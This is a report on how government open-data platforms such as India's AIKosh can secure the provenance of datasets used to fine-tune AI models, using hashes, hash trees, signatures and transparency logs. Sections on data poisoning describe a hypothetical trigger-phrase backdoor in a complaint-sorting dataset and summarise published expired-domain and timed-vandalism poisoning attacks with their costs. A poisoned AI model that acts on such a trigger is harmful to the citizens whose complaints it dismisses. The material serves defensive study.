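# Provenance and integrity of government open data used to fine-tune AI models

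## State data platforms and the path from a published dataset to a fine-tuned model

A state data platform is a government-run website that publishes datasets for reuse, including for training artificial intelligence (AI). India's AIKosh and the United States' data.gov are examples. Developers download the data to adapt AI models to a country's languages, institutions or public services. The adapted model is called a local model. A common way to make one is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

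Many people handle the data before they reach the model, and any of those people can change them. Integrity means that nobody has changed the data without authorization since a stated point in time. Provenance is the record of where the data came from, who handled them and what those people did to them.

### Why governments supply the data

For many languages, training data does not exist until someone creates it. Amitabh Nag, who heads Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme, told a conference in December 2026 that it began with no digital data for the less-resourced languages, so it sent people into the field with pictures. They described the pictures aloud and translated the descriptions, and the recordings were used to build a base model. According to Prokerala's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026), Indian states now run their own collection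 campaigns, some paid and some unpaid, including one for Konkani in Goa. A company would struggle to earn back the cost of such work for a language with few speakers.

The other motive is independence. *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a paper from the government's Press Information Bureau, presents shared datasets as a way for developers to avoid building everything from scratch, and models trained on Indian data as a step towards technological self-reliance. At a workshop in August 2026, the head of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, linked data to India's "sovereign AI ambitions", according to News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission organises workshop on AIKosh to strengthen India's AI-ready data ecosystem* (2026).

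India's AI mission allocates about 200 crore rupees (2 billion) of its five-year budget of 10,372 crore to the datasets platform, according to figures reproduced in Sachdeva's *Accessing AI Data*. That is roughly 2%, compared with 44% for computing power. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that these priorities are backwards because computing gets cheaper every year without public money, while India's real advantage lies in its languages.

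### AIKosh

The Indian government launched the data platform AIKosh on 6 March 2025 with 316 datasets. Most of them were for building or validating translation tools for Indian languages, according to The Hindu's *Government launches data platform for Indian AI models* (2025). Two weeks later, a minister told Parliament that the platform existed to give access to non-personal data for AI and that the government had no plan to sell the data. His written answer, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Monetisation of Non-Personal Data* (2025), also said that data owners would set the terms of access. "Non-personal" here covers data that a law or a publisher treats as not relating to an identifiable person, which often includes anonymised personal data.

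AIKosh has grown quickly since then. PIB counted 5,722 datasets from 54 contributing entities in December 2025. An undated count on AIKosh's home page lists more than 12,000 datasets and 503 organisations. The newest figure, over 15,000 datasets and 300 models, comes from *IndiaAI Mission Organises Workshop on AIKosh to Strengthen India's AI-Ready Data Ecosystem* (2026), a summary of a government release by the exam-preparation site SuperKalam. Between the 7,541 datasets that PIB reported on 10 February 2026 and the 13,970 that Sachdeva reported for 2 August, the platform gained about 37 a day. Sachdeva worries that verification has not kept up with this growth and proposes a specialist team to check the data.

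Only organisations may contribute to AIKosh. Anyone who registers starts as an "Explorer", who can search and download. To upload, a person must join a registered organisation and get its administrator's consent. An organisation registers through a representative, who supplies the details of a colleague or supervisor and one official document, such as a tax certificate. The AIKosh team then checks the application.

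AIKosh relies on state services to identify its users. Individuals sign in through MeriPehchaan, the national single sign-on, with a mobile number and a one-time password. Government employees can use Parichay, and organisation accounts rely on Entity Locker. Each upload therefore comes from a person and an institution known to the state, unlike uploads to an anonymous file-sharing site. But the login attaches nothing to the file, so a copy that has left the site carries no proof of who uploaded it.

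Contributors choose among three levels of access. Any registered user can download an open dataset. A restricted dataset appears in searches, but the contributor must approve each download. Only the contributor can see a private dataset. Open datasets are the easiest to scrutinise, but also the easiest for an attacker to study before planning a change.

### What the terms leave to the user

AIKosh's *Terms of Use* place most of the risk on people who download its data. The platform "does not actively pre-screen Content", though it reserves the right to refuse or remove it. It does not guarantee accuracy, reliability or compliance with licences, and it makes users solely responsible for any damage from downloads. Such clauses are ordinary on data-sharing sites and are not evidence that AIKosh's data are bad.

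The wording on pre-screening appears to conflict with what the platform tells contributors. According to AIKosh's FAQ, every upload is "subject to verification" by an administrator of the contributor's organisation and then by one from the platform. AIKosh's *User Manual* describes the same two approvals and an automatic process that gives each dataset a quality score. The statements are compatible if the administrators approve a listing (its source, description and licence) without undertaking to inspect the data itself. Neither document specifies what the administrators examine, and closely checking the contents of 37 new datasets a day would take a large staff.

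A contributor who publishes a model on AIKosh can link it to the datasets used to build it, and the platform displays the links. This gives developers a small but useful provenance record, because someone who learns of a fault in a dataset could look up the models that depend on it. Under the platform's terms, however, only contributors make these links, and a link does not imply verification or endorsement. A contributor can therefore omit a dataset or link one that was not used to build the model.

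When an account closes, AIKosh undertakes to make commercially reasonable efforts to delete the user's public and private content within 90 days. It keeps what the user added to other people's datasets and models, and it may retain information for legal or archiving reasons. The manual requires contributors and administrators to transfer their datasets and models to a colleague before deleting their accounts, so a dataset should remain available after one employee leaves. It might still be deleted if AIKosh itself closes the account, which the terms allow it to do with or without cause. Developers who trained a model on a deleted dataset would then have no public copy to check against.

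### How a user could notice a change

The standard tool for detecting an altered file is a hash, a short fixed-length value that a program computes from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, reduces a file of any size to 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file produces a different hash. A developer who recorded the hash at download can later compute the hash of a fresh copy to check whether the two copies match. This check can fail if the original hash came from the same website as the file, because an intruder who can replace the file can often replace the hash too.

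A digital signature addresses that weakness. The publisher uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a value from the file's hash that nobody without the key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the file and that it is unchanged, even if the copy came from a stranger. The protection lasts as long as the private key stays secret. Public logs can extend it from one file to a dataset's whole history.

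The manual's text mentions no hash, checksum or signature for datasets, though AIKosh may well compute such values internally. The manual does describe a version history in which editing a dataset's files creates a new version and users can load earlier ones. The automated download service also accepts a version number. A developer can therefore record which version they used and request it again, but must trust the operator to return the same bytes.

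The manual also lists the fields that an outside system must supply when it sends a dataset's description to AIKosh. They include the file's size, the number of rows and columns and, for each column, the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation. These values would expose a truncated file or a clumsy edit, but not a careful edit such as swapping the labels of two rows, which makes two records wrong and leaves all of these values unchanged.

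The exact contents of a dataset are even harder to establish when AIKosh does not hold the data. Contributors can list datasets hosted on Kaggle, Hugging Face and GitHub. For Kaggle, AIKosh fetches a description and a redirect link. For GitHub, it takes the latest version of the project's main branch, which the project's owner can change at any time. An organisation can also keep the files on its own server and have AIKosh give users a temporary download link. The manual describes approval before publication but does not mention new approval when a file on an outside server changes. AIKosh encrypts data in storage and in transit, which hinders eavesdropping but does not stop someone with legitimate access from changing the data.

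### Platforms that work differently

Portals elsewhere usually link to files rather than host them. The American data.gov is mainly a catalogue of descriptions collected from federal agencies, and most entries link to files on the agencies' own servers. The European Union's data portal is further removed from the files because it gathers many of its entries from national catalogues. A catalogue could sign its entries to authenticate them, but this would not authenticate the linked files. Only the agency that holds a file can vouch for it, and that agency can also edit the data.

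According to the Press Information Bureau, India's National Data and Analytics Platform hosts datasets from many government agencies, covering 52 ministries, and presents them in one coherent format with tools for analysis. This is convenient for users, but it adds a processing step between the agency and the public. Reformatting changes a file's bytes, so a hash of the agency's original will not match the platform's version even when every figure is correct.

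AIKosh mixes these designs and adds non-government contributors. The same search page can return a ministry's table stored on AIKosh and a university's corpus stored elsewhere, with different assurance behind each. More such platforms are appearing. In August 2026, Karnataka launched one that gathers public datasets from multiple sources into one searchable site (ThePrint, *Karnataka launches Tathyakosh to make public data easier to discover*, 2026).

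### What fine-tuning does with a dataset

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Its developers set them in a large initial round of training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text. Fine-tuning continues this training on new examples.

Take a dataset that pairs English sentences with Konkani translations. For each pair, the training program feeds in the English sentence x and reads off the probability p that the model gives to each successive word y of the Konkani one. It then computes an error, called the loss:

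L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss L is calculated by taking the probability of the correct word at each position t, given the English sentence and the Konkani words so far, and adding up the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A word with probability 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one with probability 0.5 adds only 0.7. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower L, then goes on to the next examples. Variants that need fewer computing resources leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of extra ones.

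Fine-tuning uses the file as its only standard of correctness, so if a row contains a wrong translation, training makes the model more likely to produce it. After training, the dataset remains in the model only as small adjustments spread over many weights. Correcting the row on the platform therefore does not change a model already trained on it. The developer has to hear of the correction and train the model again.

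It is hard to say which Indian models were trained on AIKosh datasets. The government has identified 20 model proposals for support, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), including Sarvam AI's models of 30 and 105 billion weights and the multilingual models of BharatGen, a project led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Sachdeva writes that both Sarvam and BharatGen trained on AIKosh datasets, but she cites no document from either. The evidence for Bhashini is stronger because its own chief has described collecting speech and translations and tuning models on them. That account explains the programme's method but not which dataset versions were used for any one model, which someone tracing a fault would need to know.

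### Six steps and their weak points

The route from a person's words to a model's weights has six steps. Each step is vulnerable in a different way, and the table lists one threat for each.

| Step | What happens | One threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collection | Field workers, volunteers or agencies record speech, text or figures | A participant submits false or planted entries |
| 2. De-identification | The data holder removes or masks names and other identifying details | The remaining details still point to a person |
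| 3. Upload | A contributor sends the files and describes them | Someone with a stolen password or access key uploads altered files |
| 4. Hosting or linking | The platform stores the files or points to another server | The outside server's owner swaps a file after approval |
| 5. Download and mixing | A developer takes a copy, cleans it and adds other data | The developer loses track of which version and rows went in |
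| 6. Fine-tuning | The training program adjusts the weights | A pattern hidden in the data becomes a behaviour of the model |

When the public contributes data, collection is the step most exposed to tampering. Bhashini runs campaigns asking for voluntary contributions to reach languages that no archive covers, but an open call also lets people submit bad data on purpose. A signature applied later, at upload, would not reveal the bad data, because it only detects changes made after signing.

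De-identification often happens outside the platform, where its operators cannot see it. AIKosh offers anonymisation tools, but the manual makes contributors solely responsible for masking and deleting sensitive data in files that stay on their own servers. This data can be personal. Tech Observer (2025) lists farmers' queries to government call centres among the data sources that an Indian minister has promoted for AI, and a caller who asks about a failed crop may well mention a village or a debt. Official guidance is recent. On 31 October 2026, the ministry launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). The government has also considered data trusts, which would host datasets for particular sectors under defined rules of use. Prokerala's *Govt considers pilot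 AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026) describes a possible first trial.

Routine downloading and mixing also break the trail from a published dataset to a training file. AIKosh lets users run database queries on a structured dataset and save the result as a new file, whose hash matches no published version even though every row is genuine. Developers then remove duplicates, correct spellings and add text from other sources. Unless they record each operation, nobody can later trace the training file back to the dataset on the platform.

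Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to change how a model behaves. An attacker might want to cause broad damage, for example by scrambling the labels on photographs of crop pests so that a detector fails, or to make a narrow change, such as getting a farm-advice model to recommend one brand of pesticide. An attacker can poison a dataset at any of the first five steps, and the effect appears at the sixth.

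A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose a dataset for sorting citizens' complaints contains some rows with an odd phrase, each labelled "no action needed". A model fine-tuned on it could sort ordinary complaints correctly but dismiss any complaint that includes the phrase. A developer who tested the model on ordinary complaints would see good results.

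### Unchanged, true and safe

"Trustworthy" can refer to any of three properties of a dataset, and a dataset can have one without the others.

Hashes and signatures test whether data are unchanged, meaning that they match what the publisher released at a stated time. They do not detect errors made before then, so a file with a clerk's typing error in a district's rainfall table still passes. When the department corrects the figure, the new file fails the check against the old hash, even though it is more accurate.

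Data are true if they describe the world correctly. Checking this requires a second source, such as another rain gauge or a fluent Konkani speaker, because no computation on the file alone can establish it. Truth in this sense matters little for some training data. For example, an authentic recording of someone describing a picture in Konkani is still useful for learning how the language sounds, even if the description is wrong.

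Whether data are safe to train on depends on what the model will do. A model trained on accurate, unaltered complaint letters could repeat a complainant's name and illness to a stranger. Accurate records can also mislead if someone selects only the cases in which one district's officials behaved badly. The same letters might be harmless in a tool that sorts mail inside the ministry but dangerous in a public chatbot, so a platform that publishes a dataset for unknown future uses cannot determine at upload whether it is safe to train on.

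## The case for signing data and logging every version

A dataset's chain of custody is the sequence of people and computers that hold it between publication and use. Since 2025, security agencies and industry groups have urged publishers and developers to protect it with hashes, signatures and append-only records. The best reason to do this first is that other safeguards depend on it. Suppose a university checks a Konkani speech dataset for planted recordings and approves it. If someone can replace the files the next day, developers can no longer rely on the approval. The same is true of a privacy review or a licence check, because each applies only to the files that were examined.

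Signatures also give a definite answer because two hashes either match or differ, whereas a program that screens for poisoned rows will miss some and flag some clean ones. Signatures help after a model has been trained on poisoned data, too. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) proposed combining signed records so that a developer could find every model trained on a poisoned dataset, ideally before anyone deploys those models. To do that, the developer must reliably identify the exact version of the dataset, which a signed hash makes possible.

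### What the agencies and industry groups recommend

The US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI, and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The first three of its ten practices concern provenance, hashes and signatures. The agencies want publishers to sign the original data, and anyone who later revises the data to sign the revision. They also recommend a signed, append-only record of changes, so that no single party can alter the data unnoticed. They advise developers to check the stored data's certificate at the start of each training run and, if the check fails, to abort the run and audit the whole database.

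In March 2026, agencies from eight countries issued broader guidance on AI supply chains, which also covers models, software and hardware. The NSA signed this one too, but CISA did not. According to the New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, prevention often works better than detection for risks to data. But the agencies acknowledge that hashes and signatures do not detect changes made before publication. A summary of the revision, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists a new section on quarantining and testing outside data before use. The agencies therefore treat signatures as one of several defences.

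In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argues for signing on the grounds of accountability. A signature attaches a named party to a claim, such as that a file has a certain hash, that a developer built a model from certain inputs, or that a model reached a certain test score. A signed statement about how a dataset or model was produced is called an attestation. Users decide whose claims they trust and then check the signature. If a claim turns out to be false, they know whom to stop trusting. No central authority has to decide what is true, so the approach is practical for data that crosses many institutions.

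### Building a hash tree

A single hash of a whole file can show that something changed, but not where, and checking one row against it requires downloading every row. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, solves both problems.

For a table of eight records, a program hashes each record to get eight values, H1 to H8. It then joins neighbouring values in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four values. H12, for example, is the hash of H1 followed by H2. Repeating this step gives two values, then a single value called the root. The tree contains 15 hashes.

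Suppose record 5 gives a district's monthly rainfall as 112 mm and someone changes it to 12 mm. The table shows how the change propagates upwards.

| Level | Hashes at this level | Hash that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Single records | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 | H5 |
| Pairs | H12, H34, H56, H78 | H56 |
| Groups of four | H1234, H5678 | H5678 |
| Root | H12345678 | H12345678 |

Editing record 5 changes four hashes and leaves the other 11 the same. Someone with both the old and new trees can find the edit in three steps by starting at the root and following the hash that differs at each level. To hide the edit, an attacker would need a false record with the same hash as the true one, and nobody knows a practical way to make one for SHA-256.

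The tree also lets a platform prove that one record belongs to the dataset without sending the rest. For record 5, the platform sends H6, H78 and H1234. The user hashes their copy of the record to get H5, then combines H5 with H6 to get H56, H56 with H78 to get H5678, and H5678 with H1234 to get the root. If the result matches the root the publisher signed, the record is genuine.

A proof for one of eight records needs three hashes because 8 is 2³, and each doubling of the dataset adds one more. In general, a proof for one of n records needs log₂ n hashes, rounded up. A million is just under 2²⁰ (1,048,576), so a proof for one of a million records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a billion records, it would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

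When an AIKosh user saves the result of a database query as a new file, the provenance trail breaks. A hash tree built over the dataset's rows could repair it by letting the platform supply a proof for each row in the result. Proofs for 10,000 rows out of a million would take at most 6.4 megabytes, and less in practice because many share hashes. They would show that every row came from the signed version, but not that the user received every row that matched the query.

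Before building such a tree, a publisher has to set an exact format for records that everyone will use, because 1.50 and 1.5 produce different hashes even though the numbers are equal. Well-designed trees also add one marker to a record before hashing it and a different marker to a pair of hashes, because otherwise an attacker might pass off a pair as a record.

### Signing with a key or with an identity

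The publisher needs to sign only the 32-byte root. Because a change to any record changes the root, that one signature covers the whole dataset.

In traditional signing, the publisher keeps the same private key for months or years. Developers need the matching public key and some assurance that it belongs to the publisher. A certificate authority can provide this assurance by issuing a certificate, a signed statement that a key belongs to a named organisation. The arrangement is familiar, and developers can check signatures without an internet connection, but someone must guard the private key the entire time.

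Sigstore, an open-source project first built for signing software, replaces the long-lived key with a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for AI models, and the same steps would work for a dataset:

1. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, which issues a digital token confirming who they are.
2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority.
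3. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the publisher's identity. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one item.
4. The program signs the item. Nobody needs the private key again.
5. A public log records the signature and the certificate.

Developers can check the signature years later because the log records that it was made while the certificate was valid. The publisher has no long-term secret to protect, but everyone relies on the identity provider, the certificate authority and the log.

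AIKosh's government logins already provide much of what signing requires. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that supports Sigstore, recommends that sites hosting AI models become identity providers so that they can sign uploads in the uploader's name. If AIKosh did the same, each file would carry lasting evidence of who uploaded it.

For the longer term, the NSA and its partners also require signatures that resist attack by quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out a private key from the public key in most signature schemes now in use. Anyone who did this could then forge a signature on a dataset from years earlier. A census table or a speech archive may stay in use for decades, so this risk matters more for public data than for a software update that users replace within weeks.

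### What a transparency log adds

A signature identifies the signer but does not show whether other people received the same file. A dishonest or hacked publisher could send auditors one version of a dataset and developers another, each with a valid signature.

A transparency log makes it much harder for an attacker to secretly give someone a special version of a dataset. The log is a public, append-only list of signed entries, built so that anyone can detect the removal or rewriting of an entry. Each entry could hold the dataset's name, version number, root hash, signer and time. A developer would accept only a version that appears in the log, so the attacker would have to list that version publicly.

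The log is a hash tree whose records are the log's entries. Suppose it has four entries and a user saves its root, H1234. Later the log grows to eight entries. To prove that the first four haven't changed, the operator sends the user H5678, the combined hash of the four new entries. The user combines it with the saved H1234 and checks that the result matches the newly published root. If the operator had rewritten entry 2, H1234 would have changed, and the user's saved copy would not produce the published root.

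An operator could still show different logs to different people. To catch this, users or independent monitors must compare the roots they received. Someone must also read the entries. Sigstore's developers point out that monitoring can reveal a rogue insider who releases a model under the company's name, but this works only if the company looks for entries it did not expect.

A log of hashes cannot restore a lost file, so someone still has to keep a copy of each version. If a platform deletes version 3 of a dataset, the log proves that version 3 existed and lets anyone with a copy show that it is genuine.

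### What the downloader has to check

None of this protects a developer who skips the checks. A full check has five parts:

1. Decide whose signature to accept, using a source other than the page that offers the download.
2. Confirm that the signature is valid and that the certificate names that publisher.
3. Confirm that the signature appears in the transparency log.
4. Hash the downloaded files and compare the results with the signed values.
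5. Check the version number against the log.

People are most likely to get the first two checks wrong. Anyone can produce a valid signature under their own name, so a bare "signature valid" message proves very little. Sigstore's command for checking a model therefore has the user enter the expected identity and the service that vouches for it. The version check guards against a subtler trick, in which an attacker supplies an old but genuine release with errors the publisher has since fixed.

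CoSAI recommends checking the files right after download and ideally again just before use, because someone could alter them while they are stored on the developer's disks. Once the data are cleaned, they no longer match the publisher's signature. The NSA and its partners advise storing each lasting change as a new entry with a note of what changed. The developer can then sign the cleaned version together with the hash of the original, which extends the chain by one link. Provenance standards cover what else the record should contain.

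### The OpenSSF format and how far it covers datasets

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), the most developed format for signing AI files, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (June 2025). A publisher's program lists every file in a bundle with its hash and signs the list, known as a manifest. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the publisher does not have to alter or repackage the originals. OMS works with ordinary keys, certificates from an organisation's own authority or Sigstore, so a ministry could keep its existing key system.

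A model usually comes as several files, such as its weights, its settings and the table it uses to split text into fragments. Signing each file separately would let an attacker combine genuine files from different releases. A single signed manifest prevents this because it specifies which files belong together.

The signing tools and their instructions focus on models rather than datasets. Maruseac and colleagues do include datasets among the items that a bundle can contain, so a developer could sign a model and its training files together. Sigstore's developers describe datasets as a future extension, and CoSAI expects the approach to work for them "once the software components are in place". But a manifest is a list of files and hashes, so a platform could probably sign a folder of spreadsheets with the existing tools.

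Signing a dataset with OMS would still leave two gaps. OMS hashes files rather than rows, so it cannot prove that a single row returned by a query belongs to the signed dataset. If the dataset is a list of web links, the manifest covers the list but not the linked pages or images, unless the publisher adds a hash for each of them.

### The cost of checking very large files

Hashing takes time because a program must read every byte. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) measured this for AI models and datasets. On an ordinary processor, hashing a language model with 1.6 billion weights took up to 26 seconds, depending on the method. The model filled about 8.6 gigabytes, so the slowest method handled roughly 330 megabytes a second. At that rate, a 100-megabyte spreadsheet would take about a third of a second, and a terabyte of speech recordings about 50 minutes.

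The computing time needed to check most tables on a state data platform is no reason to skip the check. It matters more for large collections of audio or satellite images, particularly if a developer follows the official advice to repeat the check before every training run.

Gan and Ghodsi reduced the delay by moving the work to graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models. These chips can hash thousands of blocks at once, which suits a hash tree because each block's hash is independent. Their system, Sentry, hashed models up to 269 times faster than an ordinary processor and datasets up to 180 times faster. The 269-times gain came with the SHA-3 hashing method. With SHA-256, the gain was at most 30 times, because modern processors already have special instructions for SHA-256.

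The root of a hash tree depends on the order of the records, but training programs usually shuffle the records and often mix several sources. Sentry therefore uses a different construction for datasets, in which the program adds the records' hashes together. For example, if three records have hashes of 41, 73 and 18, and the program keeps only the last two digits of the sum, the total of 132 becomes 32, whatever order the records arrive in. To remove the second record, the program subtracts 73 and gets 59, which is also the sum of 41 and 18. Real hashes are far longer, but the method is the same. Sentry keeps one running total for each source and compares it with that source's signed value after all the records have passed through.

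With small batches of a text dataset, checking took 76% of data preparation time on the ordinary processor and 5% with Sentry. For an image dataset, the share fell from 41% to 13%. Storing a hash and a source label for every record made the text dataset 5% larger and the image dataset 6.5% larger. The increase would be greater for a table of short rows, since a 64-byte hash adds 64% to a 100-byte row, but a publisher can avoid this by storing only the final value.

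These were small, standard research datasets of 40,000 to 50,000 records, and Sentry runs only on NVIDIA chips. The running total also has a security drawback, because it can be checked only after the last record has been processed. A developer who trains while checking might discover a problem after the model has already trained on the bad data, and would have to discard that training.

### Altered copies on servers and mirrors

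Signatures work best against an attacker who changes a file after the publisher has signed it. The attacker might break into the platform, intercept a download or run a mirror (a second site offering copies of the same files). In each case the altered file fails the signature check, and the attacker cannot create a valid signature for it without the publisher's key or login. Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry for these situations and assumed that the signer and the user were honest and secure.

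This protection also makes public data easier to share. A university with a slow connection to the national platform could download from a local mirror, and a researcher could use a colleague's copy of a dataset that the platform has deleted. Volunteers could preserve and sign copies of a government's data without its help, as they have done with data.gov.

### Linked files that change after cataloguing

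Many AI datasets contain only web addresses and descriptions, and each developer downloads the images or pages. This content can change after it is catalogued, as can the outside files that AIKosh lists. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an attacker could exploit this.

Website names expire if the owner stops paying, so an attacker can buy expired names that appear in a dataset's list of image addresses and put altered images at those addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two collections, each with at least 400 million images, for $60. To find out whether anyone still downloaded such lists, they bought some expired names for each of ten datasets and counted the requests. They returned only error messages, but estimated that they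 could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

They then tested the effect on their own computers. Replacing 1,000 images in a collection of about 400 million made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that such an attack had already happened and found none.

The proposed remedy was to publish a SHA-256 hash with each web address, so that the downloading program could discard any file that had changed. This stops the attack but also rejects harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures. One dataset listed 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes, so enforcing the check would have discarded 62% of the available images.

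In response, the publishers of six of the ten datasets added hashes, and the researchers added an option to check them to the most popular downloading program. Yet three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. In 2025 the NSA and its partners made the proposal official advice, asking publishers to hash all linked data and developers to discard any data that fails the check.

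Researchers still publish links rather than the data itself, largely for legal reasons. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding a collection of disaster photographs from links, many of them dead. Its download program checks that each image arrives whole, which would catch a broken file but not a replaced one. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, released an index to 122 million documents from German academic websites, but not the text, because it is unclear whether European law allows them to redistribute it.

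The German index shows how much such a dataset can decay. In August 2026, Idahl and colleagues could still download only 36% of a sample of its web pages and 40% of its PDFs. They could download 18% of the PDFs collected in February 2013, compared with 83% of those from June 2025. Of the PDFs they could download, 56% were byte-for-byte identical to the originals.

The index's identifiers are built from hashes of the extracted text, which makes mismatches visible. But even when a PDF had not changed, the text-recognition program reproduced the stored text only 36% of the time, because its output varies between runs. A developer who rejected every mismatch would therefore discard most of the unaltered PDFs. Publishers should hash the file itself, before any software has processed it.

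State platforms are in a better position than these researchers because governments own or can license much of what they publish. The simplest defence is to store and sign a copy at the time of approval. Where AIKosh links to GitHub instead, it could link to a fixed version of the project rather than the latest one, since GitHub gives every saved version an identifier computed from its contents. Links to government websites are also less exposed to this attack than links to the website of a start-up or a finished university project, because the public cannot buy domain names reserved for government.

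Hashes do not help if the content is already bad when the publisher copies it. Wikipedia, a major source of text for many languages, releases copies of all its articles on a predictable schedule. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a vandal who timed edits to land just before the copying could have altered 6.5% of English articles in the released copy. For other languages the median was 8.2% and the highest figure 25.3%, although limits on editing would make attacks on that scale unlikely. A signed copy would still contain the vandalism, which is one of several ways authentic data can corrupt a model. Delaying the release works better. They estimated that waiting a day would let editors undo about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% after five minutes.

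### Stolen keys and hijacked accounts

Signing data shifts an intruder's target from the data to the means of signing it. A thief with a publisher's long-lived key can sign poisoned files until someone notices. If the publisher then cancels the key, every dataset signed with it comes into doubt, but if the publisher keeps the key, the forgeries remain valid. A transparency log helps because it shows which signatures existed before the theft, and developers can continue to trust those.

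Sigstore's short-lived certificates leave little for a key thief to steal, but they do not stop someone who takes over the publisher's account, because the certificate authority will issue a certificate to anyone who can log in. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that signs each model automatically when a user uploads it. Publishers hardly notice the process, which should encourage adoption, but an intruder with a stolen login would get a valid signature just as easily. On AIKosh, where individuals log in with a mobile number and a one-time password, control of someone's phone number might be enough to log in as them.

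Supporters reply that the intruder can no longer act in secret. The log records each signing, so a ministry alerted to every entry in its name would quickly learn of the false upload. A platform can also require more than one signature. If both administrators who approve each AIKosh dataset also signed the root hash, an intruder would need to take over three accounts, or trick two people into approving the file.

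These are good answers, but developers who download between the upload and the alert still get a poisoned file with a valid signature. A platform could reduce the number of victims by holding new versions for a day or two before release, but this would also delay urgent corrections.

An intruder who gets in before the signing is harder to defend against. In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, the attackers secretly added code while the company was building its software, and the company then signed the result with its own key. Thousands of customers installed the update, which had a valid signature. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of the danger of leaked keys, but the attackers got their code signed without using a leaked key. The equivalent on a data platform would be an intruder who alters a ministry's table the night before an official uploads it.

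### How many people sign, and how many check

Signatures also fail if nobody checks them. Carlini and colleagues found that two older collections of face photographs had published hashes for years. They examined the six most popular programs for downloading each collection. Only one of the six checked the hashes, and for one of the collections, that program made the check a separate step.

Automatic checking helps users who would never verify a signature themselves. In the Kaggle prototype, the site verifies each signature and displays the result, but users then depend on the site, and an intruder who controlled it could display "signed" beside anything. It would be safer if the program that loads data for training checked the signature and stopped if the check failed.

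Signing is spreading among large companies that publish models. According to CoSAI, every model NVIDIA has published in its catalogue since March 2025 carries an OMS signature. This shows that a publisher can sign everything it releases, though NVIDIA helped to write the standard and controls the catalogue.

The broadest figures on signing come from software. Programmers can sign each commit, a recorded set of changes to a project's files. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, examined 5.87 billion commits and found that 17.59% carried a signature. The share for datasets is probably much lower, since programmers have had signing tools for far longer and the new signing tools for AI are still mostly for models. The figure also does not show how often anyone verified the signatures.

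Mockus found that only 0.74% of the 62.6 million authors had signed with a personal key, while about half appeared only on commits signed with shared keys. Two shared keys accounted for 95.9% of all links between authors and keys. The one with more links belongs to GitHub, which applies it automatically when people edit or merge files through its website. A state data platform could probably raise its signing numbers just as fast by signing every upload with a single platform key. But that signature would confirm only that the platform had accepted the file, and a developer would still have to trust the platform to identify the ministry that sent it.

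## What provenance standards record about a dataset

A provenance record for a speech dataset should state where the speakers lived, what they agreed to and which recordings were removed. A valid signature on the dataset identifies only who vouches for the files. Several organisations maintain standards for provenance records so that software can read records from different publishers in the same way.

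### PROV: entities, activities and agents

Many of the newer standards draw on PROV, a general model of provenance that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted in April 2013. *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a file. An activity, such as cleaning a file, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that has some responsibility for an entity, an activity or another agent's work.

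Named relations connect files, the work done on them, and the organizations involved. For example, a cleaned file "was derived from" a raw file and "was generated by" the cleaning, which "was associated with" a contractor. If the contractor "acted on behalf of" a ministry, the ministry keeps some responsibility for the result. Recording this delegation suits governments, which often hire others to prepare their data.

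PROV does not define when one thing counts as derived from another, so whoever writes the record decides. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist's activity used the paint and produced the painting, but most people would not call the painting a derivation of that paint. A developer who loads five datasets and filters out every row of the fifth faces the same question about whether to list the fifth as a source.

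A writer can also group statements into a bundle and record who made them and when. Companion rules let a program reject an impossible history, such as one in which the contractor cleaned the recordings before anyone made them, but the program would still accept a false history with plausible dates.

### DCAT: the entry in a government catalogue

The Data Catalog Vocabulary (DCAT) began as a way to describe government catalogues such as data.gov. W3C adopted version 3 in August 2024. The United States and the European Union each have a profile of DCAT, a version with extra rules for their own portals.

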